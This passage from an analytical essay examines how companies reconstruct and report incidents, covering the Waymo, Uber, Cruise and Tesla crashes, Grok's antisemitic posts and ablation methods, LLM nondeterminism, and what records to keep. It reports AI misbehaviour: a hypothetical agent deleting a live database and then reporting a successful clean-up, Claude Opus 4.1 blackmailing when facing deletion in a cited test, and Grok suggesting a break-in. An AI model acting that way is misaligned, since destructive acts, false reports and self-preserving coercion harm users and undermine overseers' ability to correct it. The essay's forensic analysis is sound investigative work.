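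The theory behind NIEON partly supports Koopman. Engström and colleagues hold that a driver's response always depends on what the driver already expects, and that drivers who anticipate a hazard slow down in advance. A parent driving past a queue of cars outside a school at 8:30 half expects a child to appear. A model that begins at the moment of surprise leaves out anything the driver did to prepare.

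Waymo also has a reasonable case. It published NIEON more than three years before the collision, so it did not create the model to defend itself in this case. Using a fixed benchmark also prevents a company from choosing a favorable human model after each crash. NIEON is a demanding benchmark, because many real drivers near schools are looking at their phones. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers. He said a faster car would have hit the girl much harder.

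Even a consistent model can be used selectively, and Waymo chose to publish a comparison for this collision. An outsider would need the result for every collision, including any in which the simulated human did better, to judge whether the benchmark favours Waymo's cars.

Measurements could partly settle the dispute about approach speed. An investigator could use the school's camera, or a new one, to measure how fast people drive along 24th Street during an ordinary drop-off. If most pass at 12 mph, Waymo's comparison makes its car look better than it should, and if most pass at 22 mph, it makes the car look worse than it should. A court would still have to decide how fast a reasonable driver would go, since the average driver may not be reasonable.

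Another approach is to put real people in a driving simulator. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found that a skilled, attentive driver's estimated chance of preventing a collision depends strongly on the driver model, and suggested tuning such models with tests of real drivers. Unlike the pilots in Toulouse, who knew about the emergency in advance, participants in a Santa Monica simulation would need to drive past the school without knowing that a child was about to run out.

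#### The 2026 reference driver

Waymo's newer model, ReD, could address Koopman's point directly. Waymo (2026) describes it as a simulated driver that keeps updating its beliefs, handles uncertainty about what other people will do, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Unlike NIEON, it can anticipate a risk and act before a conflict develops. It also runs without human annotators, which removes the problem of marking T₁ and T₂ by hand.

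According to *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026), the model closely reproduces pooled results from earlier research and the detailed behaviour of drivers in two simulator studies. This is useful validation for emergencies, but it does not by itself establish how fast the model would drive past a school, which is the number in dispute here.

The preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) discloses that Waymo employed four of its authors and paid Delft for part of the work. But Waymo has also released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can test it. It is less clear whether an expert hired by the girl's family could use it in a lawsuit.

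The most informative run would start ReD at the stop sign on Pearl Street, before the turn, and let it set its own speed up 24th Street. If it passed the queue at 17 mph, Waymo would have a much stronger answer to its critics. Somebody other than Waymo should choose the settings, particularly the model's probability that a child will step out, because a small change in that probability could determine the speed.

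#### An inherited position in the retailer's case

The developer in the retailer's dispute could make a similar comparison. It might simulate a careful database administrator who takes over at the agent's thirty-first step, sees the label "staging" and no sign of live orders, and deletes the database in a third of the runs. The developer would then present the agent as no worse than a competent person.

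But a competent administrator might have made a backup at the second step or asked about the label at the tenth. Because the developer's simulation starts at the thirty-first step, the simulated administrator starts with everything the agent had already failed to do. The retailer should ask for runs in which the simulated administrator does the job from the beginning, and an auditor should be suspicious of any benchmark in which the human takes over only after the trouble has started.

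### Uber's re-run of the Tempe crash

In its simulation, Waymo kept the events leading up to the collision and replaced its car's response with a human driver's. Uber instead simulated a newer version of its own software after one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported that Uber ran this version on the sensor data from the crash, and that it recognised Herzberg in time and began to brake more than four seconds before the real impact.

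The run tested a fix, and it supports the claim that the newer software would have handled this crash better. But Uber's engineers knew about the crash when they revised it, so success on that one recording is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians. The run cannot show why the original software failed, because the newer version differed in many ways.

The NTSB found the explanation in the data from the original system. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object and back. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. To test that explanation by simulation, Uber would have had to rerun the original software, changing only how it tracked her movements.

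## Cruise and Tesla, where the company controlled the record

In the Tempe case, the NTSB could explain why Uber's car failed because it had the data from the original system. After two other crashes, the companies held the data, and outsiders at first received only part of it or none. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, gave an account of a San Francisco collision that left out the end of the incident. Tesla denied having data from the last seconds before a fatal crash in Florida until an expert working for the victims found it.

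### The San Francisco collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at Fifth and Market Streets. About two seconds after their light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

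Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the collision. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. The table uses Exponent's timings, counted from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, read the table's first two speeds off Exponent's graph.

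| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her without braking. | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer. | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her. | 18.6 mph |
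| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath. | 0 mph |
| 1.83 | It sets off again and drags her about 20 feet. | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good. | 0 mph |

The car set off again because its software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. The woman was so low and close that the laser sensors detected only her raised leg. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but because of a map error, the software didn't register this. It stopped after 20 feet only because her body was obstructing a wheel and the car registered a fault. Otherwise it could have gone on for up to 100 feet.

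### What Cruise told the press and the regulators

Within minutes, the car had sent Cruise a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. The complete recording was still in the car. Police agreed not to impound the car in exchange for a copy of the short video, and so left the complete recording with Cruise.

The first news reports blamed Cruise and did not mention the Nissan, so executives concentrated on correcting them. Shortly after 1 a.m., the head of government affairs proposed starting meetings with regulators by playing a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. His deputy asked for another clip that would stop when the woman landed in front of the Cruise car. Neither executive yet knew about the dragging, and they kept the clips short to show who had hit her first. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone showed either clip to regulators.

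At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this by the time Cruise briefed officials later that morning. Senior managers discussed whether to correct what the company had told the press and decided against it. Staff kept showing journalists a video that ended at the impact and telling them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

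Cruise briefed NHTSA at 10:30 a.m. Notes from the preparatory meeting describe the second movement as the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody from Cruise raised it with the agency. The engineer tried to play the full 45-second video over a poor internet connection. He paused it after the first impact to take questions and did not restart it.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. An hour later it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the rules required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". In a second report a week later, Cruise repeated the account and stated that there were no updates. Cruise first included the dragging in its third report, a month after the crash.

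California's Department of Motor Vehicles says the video it saw on 3 October ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees at that meeting remember showing the full video. Cruise's security staff examined the engineer's computer but could not determine which version he had shown. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the omission.

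### False statements and incomplete ones

Little of what Cruise said was plainly false.

| What Cruise said or showed | How far it was true |
|---|---|
| The Nissan hit the woman first. | This was true. |
| The video for journalists | The footage was genuine but ended at the impact. |
| The car came to a complete stop immediately. | It did stop, for about a twentieth of a second. Any listener would have assumed that it stayed where it was. |
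| The first written report to NHTSA | It omitted the second movement, which the rules required Cruise to describe. |
| There were no updates since the first report. | This was arguably true, because Cruise had known about the dragging before it filed the first report. |

The omission became a crime where the rules had asked for the omitted information. In November 2024, Cruise admitted a federal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks its agreement with them within three years. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* says NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million in September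 for incomplete reporting. CarPro reports that the company also had to submit a plan for improving its reports.

Cruise's admission of intent is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. The firm, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. It still published many embarrassing internal messages, so an investigation that a company pays for can produce useful evidence against that company. An outsider should probably rely more on the messages than on the conclusion about intent.

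NHTSA had the complete video before it received the misleading report, but that did not excuse Cruise. Employees had planned to let the video "speak for itself", which left regulators to notice the most serious part on their own. A developer could do the same to the retailer by handing over a very long transcript with a summary that stops at the deletion and omits the agent's next message, which reported a successful clean-up and may have delayed any attempt to restore the data.

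### What Exponent reconstructed

Exponent aligned nine camera views and compared them frame by frame with the car's records of its speed, braking and tracked objects. It worked from data that Cruise supplied, viewed much of it in Cruise's own software and interviewed Cruise's engineers. It cautioned that it could not guarantee this material was accurate or complete. Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants and criticises the heavy redactions. Two long sections of the analysis are almost entirely redacted, including their titles, so readers can follow how the car moved but cannot check much of the explanation of its software.

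Exponent's analysis included the dragging. If it had ended 1.78 seconds after the impact, when the car first came to rest, every measurement would still have been correct. But Exponent would have reported that the Nissan was the cause, that the Cruise car braked hard, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, so a reader would have seen no reason to recall the software.

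The comparison with a human driver favours Cruise only up to the first stop. It counts against Cruise in the next seven seconds, because Exponent found that an attentive human who had felt the impact would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's recall of the software in 950 vehicles concerned only what happened after that stop.

#### Whether the car could have missed her

Exponent also calculated the last moment at which the car could have braked to avoid hitting the woman. This was 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. The software sent the braking command about half a second later.

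The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before this last opportunity. But Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the software would have needed more than two seconds to react.

Others stated the conclusion more firmly when they repeated it. Cruise wrote in its announcement of the findings that its car "unavoidably struck her". Carrier Management (2024) reported that the car could not have predicted the accident, although Exponent had listed the car's failure to anticipate her movement as a contributing factor.

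Whether a human driver could have stopped in time is also a closer question than it looks. Exponent assumed that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, and only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. But adding the times overstates the difficulty, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a constant speed in the same time.

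In a rough calculation, the car was travelling at 18 mph (8.05 m/s) and was about 23.3 metres from the point of contact when the Nissan hit the woman. A driver who responded in 2 seconds would have travelled 16.1 metres before braking and about 4.6 metres while braking, stopping more than 2 metres short of her. A driver who took 3 seconds would have hit her before braking. To avoid hitting her, a driver had to respond within about 2.3 seconds, which is inside Exponent's own range.

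The calculation does not support the word "unavoidably", though Exponent may still be right that most drivers would have hit her. Some would not have noticed the Nissan's impact, and others would have seen no need to brake for something in the next lane.

Koopman objects that Exponent kept changing its standard of comparison. It excuses the car at one point because a human could not have reacted in time, and at another because the software could not recognise what it was driving over. He also looks at an earlier part of the recording, when the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the car had slowed down, it would have been further back when she landed in front of it.

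An account leaves out this acceleration if it begins with the Nissan's impact, and the dragging if it ends at the first stop.

#### Cruise's counterfactual

In its November 2023 recall filing, published by NHTSA, Cruise stated that a car with updated software "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident". Autonomous Vehicle International quotes Cruise as saying it had reviewed past driving data and run "extensive simulation tests" to find out when the problem could recur.

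The claim is about what the car would do after hitting the woman. It is probably true, since programming the car to stay put after such an impact is a fairly simple change. But like Uber's re-run of the Tempe crash, it concerns a fix made with hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a person in a different position.

NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations, and never had to settle that question. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) repeats Cruise's claim without reporting any test by the agency.

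#### How outsiders could find the missing part

Cruise controlled the car's data but not the other evidence from the scene. A contractor's photographs showed a trail of blood behind the car, and firefighters had found the woman pinned underneath it. A Cruise engineer warned colleagues that anyone could work out what had happened by comparing Cruise's video from before the impact with a bystander's video of where the car ended up. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician.

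Those sources showed that the car had moved, but explaining why required the car's own data. Even with that data, the investigation could not determine exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen that evening (Fortune, 2024).

If the retailer's database server keeps its own log of the commands it receives, the retailer has a record similar to the photographs. The log would show if a transcript ended too early, though not what the agent was reasoning about.

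### The Key Largo crash and the missing data

The dispute in the Florida case was over whether the record existed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Electrek, the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at roughly 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

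Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Their lawyers accused it of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla repeatedly denied having this evidence, until a forensic data expert hired by the plaintiffs showed that it had been there all along.

The plaintiffs also had help from an anonymous hacker, whose role is described in Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025). Gadget Review's *Tesla’s $243M Truth Bomb* reports that the hacker took only minutes to recover a file known as a crash snapshot from the car's Autopilot computer. The data showed that the car had sent this file to Tesla's servers immediately after the collision.

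Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not thought the data was there. That is possible, because a large company can fail to find a file it owns. But if Tesla could overlook its own recording of a fatal crash through several years of litigation, its statement that no data existed was weak evidence, even if sincere.

Electrek reports that the judge, Beth Bloom, sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for its behaviour in the case, using the words "willful" and "deliberate".

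The recovery worked because the computer had survived and somebody other than Tesla could examine it. Owners can easily lose that chance when a car is written off. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson warns that insurers will usually write off a badly damaged car, and advises owners to ask for it to be kept until they know what happened. An AI agent usually leaves its customer no physical evidence to keep, so a customer who wants a second copy of the record generally has to arrange one before anything goes wrong.

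### What the recovered data could show

According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the main finding was that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked Tahoe and one of the two pedestrians. This was powerful evidence for the plaintiffs because it ruled out the explanation that the system had not detected them.

Tesla replied that no car in 2019 or since would have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and he had accepted responsibility from the start. Tesla called the case against Autopilot a fiction invented by the plaintiffs' lawyers.

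The facts each side relied on are compatible. At 62 mph (27.7 m/s), a car braking at 0.8 g needs about 49 metres to stop. A system that detected the Tahoe from further away than that, with a little extra distance to allow for its own delay, could physically have stopped the car in time. But detection is not enough if the designers let the driver override automatic braking by pressing the accelerator.

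Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed about what to change in the counterfactual. Tesla assumed McGee's foot was still on the accelerator and asked whether another car would have stopped. The plaintiffs started from an earlier decision, arguing that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on that kind of road. If Autopilot had been unavailable there, McGee might have kept his eyes on the road, or he might have reached for the phone anyway. The snapshot can't show which he would have done, because it records one drive in which Autopilot was on.

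Tesla's comparison, like Waymo's, starts late. When it begins, the driver is already looking away and pressing the accelerator. A large part of the jury's task was to decide whether Autopilot had encouraged him to stop paying attention.

The plaintiffs also chose what to stress, and their choice can be as partial as the company's. "The car saw them" is a memorable phrase for a jury, but it omits the driver's use of the accelerator, just as "the driver had his foot down" omits what the sensors detected. A file is also no more complete because the company's opponent found it. The hacker's anonymity makes it hard to judge their skill or motives. The best remedy is to give both sides an identical copy of the computer's memory, so that Tesla's expert can repeat the extraction and either side can point out what the other omitted.

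### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants, calls it the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share is roughly $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million against the company.

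The parties also disagreed about how much Tesla owed. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that they had agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages at a multiple of compensatory damages. Tesla based the cap on only its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce its total to $172 million. The plaintiffs based it on all of the compensatory damages, in which case the cap has no effect.

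The division of fault suggests the jurors accepted much of what both sides said about the crash. They did not explain their reasons, so nobody can tell how much the recovered data affected the result, or whether the years of denials made them more willing to punish Tesla.

Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026. Electrek quotes her finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and reports that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

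In July 2026, the Chamber and its allies filed a brief urging the court not to hold manufacturers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, it will matter much less whether a car with such features would have avoided the crash, because Tesla would have had no duty to build one.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges only the $200 million punitive award. The group argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment and points out that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The court could accept that argument and still leave the finding about Autopilot in place.

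## Grok's July 2025 posts and the difficulty of re-running a language model

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Hitler in July 2025. Anyone could read its replies, but the software and instructions that produced them were on xAI's servers. Outsiders could not examine those servers, whereas the Florida plaintiffs' expert could look for Tesla's missing data in the car's own computer. xAI ran its own tests and published a diagnosis four days later.

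### xAI's diagnosis

Grok replies publicly to users who tag it on the social network X. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved it significantly. By the following Tuesday, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", as NPR reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with Jewish people, it named Hitler. According to Jewish Insider, it also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and assaulting him. Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office.

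xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. A personal website, *Groks instructies*, preserves the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. the night before, a change to code upstream of the bot had accidentally added eleven out-of-date instructions to its input. xAI then looked for the harmful ones through "multiple ablations and experiments", a passage that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also quotes. An ablation removes one component or instruction at a time to see which removal makes the failure disappear.

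The company blamed three of the eleven instructions. They told Grok:

- to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend politically correct people
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- to reply like a human, keep things engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

xAI believed these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. The company deleted all eleven instructions, restructured the system and tested it again, partly by simulating the threads that had triggered the replies.

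xAI published the instructions and the times, which is more than Waymo disclosed about its 14 mph figure. It did not publish the number of runs, the test prompts, the model version, or the failure rates before and after each removal. A reader can't tell whether deleting the three lines cut the failures from 40 percent to zero or from 2 percent to 1.

Even the wording of the instructions is slightly uncertain. The explanation puts particular blame on an instruction to "follow the tone and context", but none of the eleven instructions contains those words. The phrase is probably a loose paraphrase, but a model can respond differently to a paraphrase, so anyone repeating the ablation needs the exact text.

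### Rival explanations

Some of Grok's offensive posts may predate the eleven instructions that xAI blamed. According to thezvi's *No, Grok, No*, Grok was already claiming that Jewish executives fill Hollywood films with progressive ideology before the worst posts appeared. If Grok posted any of these claims before 11 p.m. on 7 July, the instructions cannot have caused them.

xAI had also just made other changes to Grok's system prompt, which it had been publishing since May, when it blamed an unauthorised modification for an earlier scandal. Over the weekend before the Hitler posts, it added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line on the Tuesday, NPR reported. Commentary on CBS News described the added line as a likely key factor, along with one about media bias, but neither is among xAI's eleven lines. Wyatt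 Walls, who tests language models, pointed to a larger change two days earlier that had removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results.

Several experts doubted that a prompt alone could explain the posts. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely explanation (*How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*). The American Prospect (2025) describes research in which training a model to write insecure computer code also made it praise Hitler. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly launched its next model, Grok 4, on X (Value the Markets, *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*). Walls suspected the same because Grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk,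 and Grok 4 also tended to consult Musk's opinions (Read, *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*).

Messing and Ringer spoke before xAI gave its explanation. In August, the company's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote to members of Congress that the incident was "a bug, plain and simple". She said it involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. The passages Jewish Insider quotes from her letter contain no test results. A different group of lawmakers had asked whether pre-release tests had shown any sign of antisemitism. Senator Jacky Rosen, who led that group, later told a hearing that xAI had "failed to answer any of our questions", according to her office's *Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit to Not Using AI Bot*.

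Some evidence supports xAI's account. Thezvi notes that users reported the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public one did not. This suggests that the cause was specific to the public bot, such as its instructions. The reports would also fit an early launch of Grok 4 on the public bot alone. A log of which model wrote each reply would show which explanation is correct.

On 12 July, the day xAI called the cause independent of the underlying model, Musk posted that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post. The two statements are compatible if the instructions triggered behaviour that the model had already learned in training. Lim could then be right that nobody had changed the model, even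 though it was part of the cause.

xAI's repair does not help to distinguish these explanations. Within a few days the company removed the published line, deleted the eleven instructions, restructured the system and announced a ban on hate speech that would apply before Grok posts. If the bot then behaved better, any of these changes could have been the cause.

### What an ablation can establish

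Suppose a bot's prompt contains two instructions, "be blunt" and "match the tone of the thread", and an investigator measures how often the bot produces hate speech. A good ablation, in which the investigator removes one instruction and measures again, can show that the instruction made a difference in that setting. It can't show that the instruction was the only cause, and it can miss a cause altogether.

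| Instructions in the prompt | If the failure needs both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| "Be blunt" only | 1% | 20% |
| "Match the tone" only | 1% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |

When the failure needs both instructions, removing either one cuts the rate from 20 to 1 percent. One investigator could blame the first instruction and another could blame the second, and each could point to a drop of 19 percentage points. Together the two drops add up to 38 points, although the original failure rate was only 20 percent.

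If either of two instructions is enough to cause the failure, removing them one at a time won't prevent it. Both instructions will then look harmless, and the investigator may blame the model.

Testing all four combinations shows which pattern applies. Eleven instructions have 2,048 combinations, so nobody would test them all. But xAI could have added the three instructions it blamed to a clean prompt, separately and together. It did not mention such a test in its explanation.

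The number of runs matters here too. Suppose Grok fails in 10 percent of runs and no single instruction affects that rate. An investigator removes each of the eleven instructions in turn and makes 20 runs each time. Each test has a 12 percent chance of showing no failures by luck. The chance that at least one of the eleven does so is 76 percent, and the investigator would then blame an instruction that had no effect.

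*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an Alignment Forum post on why models misbehave, cites a better-reported ablation. In a test where models faced deletion, researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail fell from 86 to 18 percent. The instruction clearly mattered, but the remaining 18 percent must have had other causes.

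An ablation on a single model also provides little evidence about the model's own contribution, because the model is the same in every run. Measuring that contribution requires giving the same instructions to a different model. Outsiders could do this for Grok by giving several other chatbots xAI's eleven instructions and the surviving public threads. If none of them praised Hitler, the instructions alone would be a poor explanation for Grok's posts.

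### Why identical inputs give different outputs

All these experiments assume that the investigator can recreate the original conditions. Random sampling is one obstacle. In practice, outputs vary even with the temperature set to zero, which should remove the randomness by making the software always choose the most probable next fragment of text.

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, investigated why a language model can give different outputs to the same prompt (Zhang, *Notes & Learnings*, 2025). They sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different outputs (Morph, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2026).

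The variation begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The lab attributes the varying order to changes in the server's load, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on demand. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Many engineers thought the order varied because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable times, but the lab found that this was not the main reason.

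The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable text fragments the model picks, and all later text builds on that choice. In principle, the retailer's agent could have deleted the database because of how heavily other customers were using the system at that moment.

The lab fixed this by rewriting the underlying routines to do their sums in the same order whatever the batch size. All the outputs then matched, and the lab released its code. According to Morph, full determinism adds about 34 percent overhead, so developers have a reason not to use it for every customer. It also has to be running when the incident happens. If the developer switches it on afterwards, the replays will match each other but may not match the original.

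Rounding is still a weak explanation for a replay that looks nothing like the log. If the original ran at zero temperature, an investigator can feed the logged text back through the model one fragment at a time. With the right model and input, almost every logged fragment should be the most probable next fragment or very close to it. A long run of mismatches suggests that the developer has loaded the wrong version or left something out of the input.

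The input can also change between the incident and the replay. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) lists edits to Grok's published prompt on 12 and 15 July, so a test with the later prompt would not test the version of Grok that praised Hitler. Screenshots may not show the full input, because users can include invisible instructions in their messages to Grok. Some chatbots also carry notes from a user's earlier conversations into new ones.

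Live search makes a model harder to re-run because the incident itself can change the search results. A week after the posts, xAI reported that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had been searching the web and finding the "MechaHitler" meme (Willison, 2025). An investigator who asked Grok that question with live search would have been measuring the effect of the news coverage.

### What to save

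*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* uses the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model acted as it did. A developer must first monitor its agents, or it may never notice the incident. The monitor must also raise few false alarms, because each investigation takes a lot of skilled work. A faithful replay needs several things beyond the saved transcript and file snapshots that the post treats as a minimum.

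| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The complete input, after all software has finished adding to it | The investigator tests a published prompt that lacks the instructions at issue. |
| The exact model version, in a form that still runs | The replay tests a successor. |
| The temperature, other sampling settings and random seed | Nobody can repeat the same random draws. |
| The serving software, the type of processor and the batch sizes | Rounding can send the text in another direction. |
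| Memory and notes from earlier sessions | The model lacks information that it had at the time. |
| Every search result and tool reply, as the model received it | The replay uses web pages or data that have since changed. |
| The model's output before and after any filter | A filter's failure looks like the model's, or the reverse. |
| The chain of thought | The investigator has fewer ideas about which causes to test. |

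A developer could easily neglect the last row by keeping only an automated monitor's verdict on the reasoning, such as "no sign of deception". The post argues that even a monitor that answered every yes-or-no question correctly would not be enough, because investigators need to read the reasoning to work out which questions to ask.

The retailer could ask for these items in its contract with the developer, starting with the complete input, because it is the hardest to reconstruct later.

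An investigator can misinterpret even a full record. The same post suggests a way to check for this, using a task in which an agent repays a friend. One model gets secret instructions to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. Another does the task honestly, and the researchers then edit its record to show the wrong address throughout. Both records end in the same bad payment, but a sound investigation should incriminate only the first model. The post calls this version "hacky", but researchers could use a large set of such pairs to measure how often a method blames an innocent model, which is close to the error rate that judges consider under *Daubert*.

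### When the failure does not come back

A developer may re-run an incident, see nothing wrong and suggest that the failure was a fluke or that the fix has worked. How much this proves depends on the number of runs. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate p compatible with n independent runs without a failure, at 95 percent confidence, is the rate at which the chance of such a result, (1 − p)^n, equals 0.05. For small p, this rate is roughly 3/n. Fifty runs without a failure therefore still allow a true rate of about 6 percent.

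| True failure rate | Chance that 50 runs show no failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 61% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | about 30,000 |

The bottom row matters most for a widely used product. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations will almost never appear in a test of 50 conversations, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

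xAI's retest of the triggering threads was a sensible choice, because failures should be much more common there than in ordinary conversations. Its value still depends on the missing numbers. If a thread had produced hate speech in 10 percent of runs before the fix, 20 clean runs afterwards would be weak evidence, since an unchanged bot would do equally well 12 percent of the time. If the rate before the fix had been 80 percent, even five clean runs would be convincing.

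The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situations that matter. Fifty restarts of one thread provide no evidence about other threads. With the Thinking Machines fix at zero temperature, 50 runs of the same input will all give the same answer, so they count as one observation. Deterministic software is useful for checking that two laboratories are running the same thing, but to estimate a failure rate, the investigator has to turn random sampling back on, with the settings customers use.

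Re-runs that show no misbehavior may also mean that the reconstruction is wrong. Grok misbehaved many times in one day, so if thousands of re-runs of the same threads had all been harmless, something would most likely have been missing from the input. A single incident is harder to interpret. Suppose the developer restarts the retailer's agent 3,000 times and it never deletes the database. The deletion may have been a one-in-10,000 accident, or the rebuilt database may lack whatever prompted it. Another 30,000 runs without a deletion would be strong evidence against an accident rate that high, but they would not show what the database lacks. To find that out, the developer has to vary the doubtful parts, starting with the data it took from the old backup, and see whether the agent deletes the database again.

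## Anthropic's re-runs of the 2026 Claude security incidents

When xAI explained Grok's posts in July 2025, it did not say how many runs its diagnosis was based on. In September 2026, Anthropic published a much fuller account of a failure of its own. It described many re-runs, with their results and limits, and withdrew an explanation it had given six weeks earlier.

### The incidents

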